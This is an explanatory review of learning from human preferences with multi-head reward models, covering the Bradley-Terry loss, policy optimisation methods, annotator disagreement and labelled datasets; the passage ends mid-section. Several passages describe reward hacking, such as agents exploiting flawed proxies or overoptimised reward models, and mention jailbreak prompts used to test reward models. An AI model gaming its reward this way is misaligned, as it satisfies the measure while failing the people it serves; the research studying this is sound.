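# Learning from human preferences with several reward heads

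## How agents learn from preferences, and what a reward head is

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works for a video game with a score but badly for a household robot or a chatbot, because nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour in those settings. An agent trained on a rough formula may learn to raise the number without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. In the preference-based version, people compare examples of what the agent did, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The agent trains on the reward model's scores.

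Most reward models produce one overall score. Multi-head preference learning produces several separate scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. These are usually computed by small output layers, called heads, on a single shared network.

Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, came later, and researchers now use it mostly for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

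### From comparisons to a trained agent

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and trained on the reward model's latest scores. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and marked one as better, the two as tied, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

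People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched agents that had trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent that learned from human feedback never got past the first level. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, with no hand-written reward for a backflip.

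People had to keep making comparisons throughout training, though. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played the same rally over and over. A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour that people have compared, and training moves the agent away from those.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Earlier work had used human preferences to train models for narrower jobs such as summarising; this project covered whatever customers typed in. About 40 contractors supplied the human side, in three steps:

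1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (about 13,000 training prompts).
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings (33,000 prompts).
3. The model from step 1 trained against the reward model (31,000 prompts, with no human labels).

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The contractors who supplied the labels agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The researchers evaluated the finished models on several separate qualities, such as whether a response made things up or obeyed explicit constraints, but they had trained the reward model only on overall rankings.

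### The Bradley-Terry loss

A ranking has to become a number before an agent can train on it. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. To fit a reward model, one adjusts its weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the compared pairs:

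loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person picks A. If the person did pick A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person picked B, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Training adjusts the weights to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's, and the adjustment is larger when the prediction was more wrong.

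Lambert points out that only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probabilities and loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The gap also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer A. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.0, whether those 73 thought A slightly better or vastly better. For Llama 2, Meta tried to capture strength of preference by adding a margin to the loss for pairs with a clear winner, but dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

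### Training the policy

The agent in training is the policy, written π. For a language model it is a rule that turns a prompt x into a probability for every possible response y. Standard RLHF treats the whole response as a single action with a single reward at the end. The policy does not simply chase that reward, because text far from anything people compared can get a high score and still be worthless: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the results of optimising too hard. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref:

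maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the same responses. It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and it grows when the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

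In the exact solution to this objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the starting model produces only the two responses from before, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and produces them equally often. With β = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one 82% of the time. With β = 0.5 that rises to 95%, and with β = 3 it falls to 62%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so a comparison between two reward models can mislead if β, or the amount of drift, differs between the runs.

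Real models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute this solution directly, so training has to approximate it by sampling. Four methods are common in the literature.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses and estimates each one's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average, with the help of a second network, the value model. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, and it clips each update so that the policy cannot lurch.
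- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each advantage as A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) does without a separate reward model. The exact solution above ties reward to policy, so one can rearrange it, put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the comparisons directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation.
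- **Best-of-n sampling** leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Rejection sampling makes a similar selection and then trains the policy on the responses that survive, a baseline that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds in many well-known projects, Llama 2 among them.

Training has grown well beyond the three-step recipe of 2022. Lambert describes recent models that go through many rounds of training, including some where a program computes the reward, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right. Drift penalties have become less common in those rounds, but they remain standard where the reward comes from a learned model of preferences.

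### Backbone and heads

Developers typically build a reward model from a language model. They keep the large network that reads the text, called the backbone, and replace the last layer, which predicted the next word, with a much smaller one, called the reward head, that outputs a score. The backbone turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, the features f(x, y), usually taken from the network's internal state at the final token. The reward head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a single head gives one score, r = w · f(x, y), where w is the list of weights.

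A multi-head reward model has several sets of weights on the same features:

r_k = w_k · f(x, y), for k = 1, 2, …, K

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. Response A explains the dose accurately and at length but leaves out the daily maximum. Response B is short and states the maximum but gets a detail wrong. Suppose the backbone has just three features (real ones have thousands), with f = (0.9, −0.4, 0.5) for A and f = (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) for B. The correctness head has weights (2, 0, 1), so A scores 2 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3 for correctness. The other scores are computed the same way.

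| Head | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that a person picks A on this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (2, 0, 1) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 77% |
| Safety | (0, 1.5, 1) | −0.1 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Brevity | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −1.1 | −0.1 | 27% |

Scores can be compared between responses on the same head, but not between heads, because each head has its own arbitrary zero. A's scores of −0.1 for safety and −1.1 for brevity therefore don't mean that it is safer than it is brief. The table shows that A wins on correctness and loses on safety and brevity, a pattern that disappears when a reward model combines everything into one number. Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into one, and that loss of information is the main reason people give for splitting the reward.

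Extra heads add almost no computation. With 4,096 features, three heads without bias terms have 12,288 weights in total, compared with billions in the backbone, and one pass through the backbone serves all three. However, a linear head can use only the information already in the features. Whether they contain enough information about safety or brevity depends on how the backbone was trained, and in most designs the losses from all the heads jointly update the backbone.

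### Ensembles, separate models and multi-objective reinforcement learning

The same architecture can also serve as an ensemble. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one backbone and called the result a multi-head reward model, but all three heads learned to predict the same overall preference. The heads started from different random weights, and where their scores diverge, the reward estimate is probably uncertain. The policy received the lowest of the three scores, so a response earned a high reward only if every head scored it highly.

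They tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and policy, and used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, a stand-in for true human judgment. Under ordinary PPO with one head, the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy drifted, a sign of reward hacking. The three-headed model largely avoided the fall and did about as well as three complete reward models, with less memory and training time. This is useful small-scale evidence for multi-head ensembles, but it doesn't show that separate scores for helpfulness and safety help, because the experiment didn't separate them. A gap between two heads in an ensemble indicates uncertainty about one quantity, whereas a gap between the correctness and safety heads in the painkiller table may accurately describe the response. Taking the minimum across an ensemble guards against error, but taking it across attributes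 makes the reward depend on the lowest-scoring attribute, on scales that may not be comparable.

A second related design uses a separate reward model for each attribute, with no shared backbone. This keeps different preferences apart, but each model needs the memory and computing time of a full network, which is why Ahmed and colleagues shared a backbone in their ensemble. Training the safety model cannot affect the correctness model, and neither can use features the other has learned. Results from separate models can therefore help show whether to split the reward, but not whether the heads should share a network.

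Multi-objective reinforcement learning, finally, uses several rewards but does not have to learn them. A designer might give a delivery robot one formula for speed and another for energy use, and must then decide what the robot should do when the two conflict. The field's central concept is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The same test works for single responses. Neither A nor B in the table beats the other outright, so both are Pareto-optimal if they are the only candidates. A third response that scored 1.0 for correctness, 0.8 for safety and −0.5 for brevity would score below B on all three heads, so no sensible weighting of the attributes could justify choosing it.

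Rewards can also conflict in multi-head preference learning, where they are estimates and may be wrong. A safety head is learned from a limited number of human judgments, whereas the robot's energy formula is correct by definition because the designer chose it as the goal. A policy can therefore be Pareto-optimal by the heads' scores even though people would find another policy better on every attribute the heads are supposed to measure.

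## What one reward score loses

People who want to split a reward usually argue that qualities trade off against one another, that annotators disagree, or that an agent will sacrifice whatever its reward leaves out. The premises of each argument hold only in some projects. Supporters of a single reward also have a serious reply, and simple algebra rules out the simplest way of using several heads.

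### Trade-offs behind a single number

In the painkiller example, response A was more correct, while response B was safer and shorter. An annotator who must pick one overall winner has to weigh safety against correctness, but the data records only the pick. A reward model trained on such data learns some weighting of the qualities, but nobody chose that weighting or can work it out from the score. An accurate but dangerous response can get the same score as a vague but safe one.

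Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that the score also absorbs the annotator's culture and the effects of the labelling interface. He doubts the usual theoretical justification for reducing preferences to one number. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two options, or call them equal.
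- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not change the choice.

In Lambert's view, essentially none of these holds in RLHF. People's preferences change during labelling and depend on how someone frames the question. When the options are complicated, preferences can also be circular, with a person preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

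A more practical reason to use separate rewards comes from robotics. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an untrained operator can tell whether a robot put an object in the right place, but judging the stability of its grip or the long-term wear on its parts takes an expert. If both kinds of feedback train one reward, the untrained operators' judgments can dilute the experts'. With separate rewards, each person judges only what they understand.

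The trade-off argument has two premises. First, the qualities must conflict among the responses the policy can produce. If the safest response were always the most correct one, every sensible weighting would pick it. Second, someone must have a use for the separate scores, such as weighting safety differently in a medical chatbot and a fiction-writing tool. A developer who wants one fixed balance, and whose annotators already apply that balance in their overall judgments, loses little by training on one score.

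### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.15. Overall, annotators choose A at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best-fitting gap between two scores is log(p / (1 − p)), which reproduces the observed rate p. The last column of the table uses the exact solution for the best policy, with β = 0.5 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often.

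| Labels used | Rate of choosing A | Learned gap, A minus B | How often the best policy produces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one reward | 0.60 | +0.41 | 69% |
| The 60% group, own head | 0.90 | +2.20 | 99% |
| The 40% group, own head | 0.15 | −1.73 | 3% |

The pooled gap of 0.41 describes neither group. It would be the same if every annotator chose A 60% of the time, so a single reward cannot distinguish disagreement between groups from a slight preference that everyone shares.

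Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects the annotator's choice but that the reward model never sees. The annotator's identity is one example, and the labelling instructions are another. The researchers worked out what a single reward learns in such cases. They assumed unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Under those assumptions, they proved, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count:

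BC(a) = the average, over the alternatives b, of P(a preferred to b)

Borda count is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival ranked lower on each ballot. Its result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would pick B over A, when only 40% do.

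Voters can change the winner under this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretend to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators for a real chatbot have the same incentive to misreport theirs.

Their main example shows how a single score can lose the strength of people's preferences. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, while low-income students badly need the information. Suppose that seeing it lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons favour leaving them out, so the chatbot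 learns to omit them.

The researchers also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the single reward still generally ranks responses by average utility. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some responses more than others. They showed that, in general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Separate heads don't remove that limit. A head for each income group would show that the groups disagree about the grants, but not that low-income students have ten times as much at stake, because a choice of A over B doesn't record how much the choice matters.

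An experiment in the same paper shows what happens when the labelling instructions are hidden. The researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves. Using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

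| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in picking the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did worse on each test than the specialist for that test. This is direct evidence of a loss, though it concerns how reward models rank responses, not how trained policies behave. Someone would still have to combine the two specialists' scores, since the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying helpful responses. The researchers also reduced the loss without splitting the reward by attribute. They trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, then ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate from the low end of that distribution. One version ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and had a helpfulness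 accuracy of 66.2%. This method did not require information about which instructions the annotators had followed.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how badly a single reward must fit a group of annotators. Let φ be the weights of the pooled reward, φ_u the weights of the reward that fits group u, and η_u the group's share of the feedback. Then:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D)

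D is the largest possible size of a feature vector. ε measures how distinctive the group is, by how much further its preferences lie from those of some comparison group than any other group's do. The result assumes that ε is positive and that the reward is linear in its features. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to the policy, proving that a group with distinctive tastes gets less reward from the shared policy than from one trained for that group alone.

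Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. The term is accurate but sounds more damning for single rewards than it is, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, however many rewards are used to train it. They acknowledge that learning a reward for each group does not resolve this conflict, so they add a fairness rule that trains the policy for whichever group is currently worst off.

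In one set of experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The fairness rule's advantage over a single reward was smaller when the groups were equal in size. In one dataset, using the rule instead of a single reward raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 56.0% to 57.5% for one group and from 52.0% to 60.0% for the other, measured on 50 test prompts.

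### Qualities missing from the reward

An agent can also do harm by improving exactly what its reward measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people value. People's utility rises with each attribute, but resources are too limited to raise all of them forever. The agent optimises a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes.

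Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the proxy, and get a higher score.

One example is a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in that order, and maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. As it moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), the proxy rises from 2 to 10 and utility rises from 16 to 20. If the system keeps maximizing the proxy and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). The proxy has then risen to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, less than at the start, and someone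 tracking only the proxy would not see the drop.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall very low. An incomplete reward does less harm where attributes don't compete for resources or can't fall far.

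This is a good argument for covering more attributes but a weaker one for scoring them separately. A single score that correctly valued all four attributes would avoid the problem, while a model with heads for only three of them would still have it. Separate heads could even make the reward less complete, because they score only the named attributes, while an annotator's overall verdict can reflect anything the annotator notices.

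Separate scores do suit one of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. This remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require. With a head for each attribute, a developer can do this by changing the weights. The other remedy, preventing the agent from changing any attribute that its reward omits, does not depend on the number of heads. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among proposals to limit how strongly agents optimise a flawed objective, and such limits also work with one score or many.

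In an Alignment Forum essay, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that several objectives can restrain one another. For example, an agent told to maximise both happiness and autonomy has a reason not to confine people, even in pleasant conditions. They acknowledge that someone must put the objectives on comparable scales so that one doesn't dominate the rest, and that more objectives may make an agent harder to predict.

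### The case for a single reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. On this view, a designer who has to balance safety against speed can weight the two and add them into a single reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton, talking to them after a lecture in 2015, denied that problems with several objectives exist at all. Silver, Sutton and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is enough* and suggested that maximising reward could produce intelligence and its associated abilities.

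Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and safety. The third is Pareto-optimal, yet no weights will select it, because if the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always gets at least 5 and the compromise gets 4. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores does select the compromise. But an agent that flips a coin between the extremes averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both scores. The compromise is better only if each outcome matters, as it does when the coin flip would give half the users a completely unsafe answer.

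They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision, whereas an agent that has seen only the total must learn again from a new total. These benefits require an algorithm that learns about each reward separately, which generally takes more computation.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues identified the conditions under which Sutton's claim is true. A single reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind it obey the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about how delay affects the value of outcomes. Hard constraints can break these axioms. Suppose the goal is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average safety at zero or above. Option A scores (1, 0) for helpfulness and safety, and option B scores (5, −1), so A is preferred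 because B violates the safety constraint. Mixing each option half and half with a third that scores (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) for A and (2.5, 0) for B. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the one containing B is now preferred. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option in equal proportion must not change which is preferred.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can call such a goal irrational, but an engineer who has to meet a legal safety limit can reply that it is still the goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that writing down a single reward already rules out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. The theorem clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't determine which goals a designer should have.

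Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single reward, computed from the current state and action, ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, then that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce the rankings produced by maximising the worst reward, meeting a threshold or putting one reward strictly before another. This standard is demanding because the single reward must rank every policy correctly. If it only has to make one chosen policy the best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists.

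The limit also applies to only some chatbot objectives. Standard RLHF gives one reward to a whole response, so a designer can use the lower of a response's helpfulness and safety scores as its single reward. The theorem matters when a rule applies to averages over many responses, such as a minimum average safety score.

### Why a fixed weighted sum adds nothing

A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues put the strongest objection to split rewards in general terms. If an agent computes several scores and then combines them with a fixed function, it is doing ordinary single-reward learning with a more complicated reward. For linear heads on a shared backbone, the reward isn't even more complicated. Suppose a developer combines K heads with fixed weights a_k:

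r = Σ a_k r_k = Σ a_k (w_k · f) = (Σ a_k w_k) · f

The expression in brackets is another list of weights, so the combined score is the output of a single linear head. In the painkiller example, adding the three heads' weights with equal importance gives one head with weights (1, 2, 2). That head scores A at 0.9 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.1 and B at 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.2, the same totals as the three separate scores. A policy trainer that receives only the total therefore gets the same input from one head as from three.

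The same goes for the divided annotators. If a developer gives each group a head and weights the heads by the groups' sizes, the combined gap is about 0.6 in favour of A, compared with 0.41 for the pooled reward. The policy still favours A for everybody, slightly more strongly than before, so the 40% who prefer B gain nothing from having their own head.

The reader of the essay still saw two uses for separate scores. A person can inspect them, and can change how they are combined while the system is running. Inspection helps find faults, but it does not change the policy until someone acts on it. The policy itself improves only if at least one of the following happens.

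1. **Richer labels improve the features.** The derivation holds the features f fixed, but the heads' losses usually train the backbone too. Labels for correctness and safety may teach it distinctions that overall verdicts leave buried. Once training is over, a developer could merge the heads into one and keep the whole benefit. A fair test must therefore give the single-head model the same information, or extra data could explain the result.

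2. **The weights vary with context, or the scores combine non-linearly.** A gating network can give safety more weight for a medical question than for a poem, which replaces the fixed a_k with weights a_k(x) that depend on the prompt. A rule can also refuse to let brevity make up for a dangerous error. A single head on good enough features could learn to imitate either arrangement, because the features already depend on the prompt and the response. The practical question is whether separate heads make such a rule easier to learn from limited data, or easier for people to set.

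3. **The policy trainer treats the scores separately.** It might raise helpfulness while holding average safety above a threshold, or compute an advantage for each head before adding them. In GRPO, for example, dividing each head's scores by their own spread within a group of responses changes the heads' relative influence from one prompt to the next, so the a_k are no longer fixed.

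## Collecting separate preference labels

A reward head for one attribute needs labels for that attribute, which choices about which response is better overall don't supply. Researchers collect these labels by asking people to rate each response on several attributes, asking people to choose between two responses on one attribute at a time, or having a language model score responses against written criteria.

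### Ratings of single responses

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes Nvidia's open dataset of human ratings, which has the same name. Annotators read a prompt, often with earlier turns of conversation, and then rated two responses one after the other, scoring each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Seeing both responses helped annotators keep their scores consistent. Complexity and verbosity describe a response without judging it, so a developer who trains heads on them must still decide how much of each is desirable.

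About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were far apart. The researchers kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, so each response has 15 ratings, five from each annotator. They discarded about half of all annotations. They also left out non-English prompts and most prompts containing code, because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

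### Choices on one attribute

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) instead collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of harms. They then compare two responses to the same prompt and independently choose which is more helpful and which is less harmful. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, they choose a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful.

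*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) scaled this up to 166,800 pairs of responses, and labelled 265,000 individual responses for safety, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Annotators also made a single overall choice on the same pairs, for research. The safety labels matter because choosing the less harmful of two responses doesn't show whether either is safe. In one example, both responses explain how to break into a government database. Annotators chose one as less harmful, but labelled both unsafe and rated the harm in both as severe.

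The project employed 28 full-time annotators at roughly $8 to $9 an hour, and eight more people checked quality. GPT-4 suggested labels with explanations before the annotators decided, so the labels are less independent than they look.

### Scores from an AI judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for all the scoring. GPT-4 received a prompt, four responses from different models, and a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant. It scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing uncertainty where it is warranted) and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. With 63,967 prompts and four responses to each, this produced just over a million scores.

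AI labels are cheaper and easier to collect in bulk, but they have the judge's biases. GPT-4 tends to favour its own writing, and it was one of the 17 models that wrote the responses. OpenAI's terms also restrict using its models' output to build competing systems.

Cui and colleagues compared a reward model trained on the average of the four scores with one trained on a single overall score from GPT-4. The model trained on the average predicted human choices with 71.0% accuracy across four test sets, compared with 69.9% for the other. Most of the difference came from one test set. The gain may be due to how GPT-4 scored the responses, since it gave the separate scores with all four responses side by side but gave the overall scores one response at a time.

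### What a binary choice leaves out

The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner and a loser, so developers often convert ratings into choices. A pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, or a pair rated 4 and 5, where both responses are good. Pairs with equal ratings are excluded because they have no winner.

Ratings lose information too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released choices between responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had made alongside their ratings. The options ran from "slightly better" to "much better", and ties weren't allowed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early tests, choices derived from ratings trained worse reward models than choices collected directly, though ratings and choices worked about equally well when annotators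 had given them directly.

Recording the strength of a preference keeps more information, but people use rating scales differently. Nvidia hired two labelling firms for a later dataset that recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response. One firm's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while the other's tended to rate the two responses as nearly tied. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspect in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the firms trained their annotators differently, although one firm may have had easier prompts.

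One person's choice also leaves out how many others would agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated this by having Llama 3 make each choice ten times. If k of n simulated judgments favour A, they add a margin to the loss:

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A nine-to-one vote gives a margin of 0.8, and an even split gives zero. On 106 test pairs where several answers could be right, using the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public preference from 0.57 to 0.63. It made almost no difference on 44 pairs with one right answer.

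### Whether separate questions raise agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement on graded scales with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, ratings of 0 and 4 count as 16 times as much disagreement as ratings of 0 and 1.

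| Dataset | Labels | Labellers | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 responses, rated 0–4 on five attributes | About 1,000 people | κ from 0.43 to 0.79 after filtering |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 pairs, with separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness | 28 people, helped by GPT-4 | 82% to 88% among annotators, reviewers and GPT-4 |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses, scored 1–5 on four aspects | GPT-4 | 59.7% with individual people |

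These figures aren't comparable. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, which probably raised their agreement with it. For the UltraFeedback figure, three students chose an overall winner or a tie for each of 400 pairs, only 100 of which came from the dataset itself. Chance agreement was 33%, and the students agreed with one another on 55% to 58% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another, but they didn't rate honesty separately, so we can't tell from this test whether GPT-4's honesty scores match human judgments.

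Safe RLHF provides the most direct evidence that asking about helpfulness and safety separately improves the labels. Dai and colleagues had annotators compare responses from their first round of training both on each quality separately and on overall preference. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness choices and 66.5% of safety choices, compared with 61.7% of overall choices. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

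HelpSteer2 gives a less favourable picture:

| Attribute | κ at first | κ after filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Annotators agreed as much on correctness as on helpfulness, which is close to an overall verdict, but less on the other attributes. Kappa was low for coherence partly because nearly every response was coherent, which made chance agreement high. Asking for one overall choice worked at least as well as asking for attribute ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa for overall choices was 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 after.

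The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two projects. Many of Safe RLHF's prompts invite harmful answers, so annotators making an overall choice must weigh helpfulness against safety. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, where that conflict is rarer. Separate questions seem to help most when an overall choice would require a difficult trade-off.

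### Why annotators disagree

Filtering makes annotators look more unanimous than they are. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2, including those left out of the published version, and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Agreement on preferences, measured by kappa, was 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. Annotators favoured different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference.

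The researchers then examined samples of these disputed pairs by hand. The main causes were as follows, and one pair could have several.

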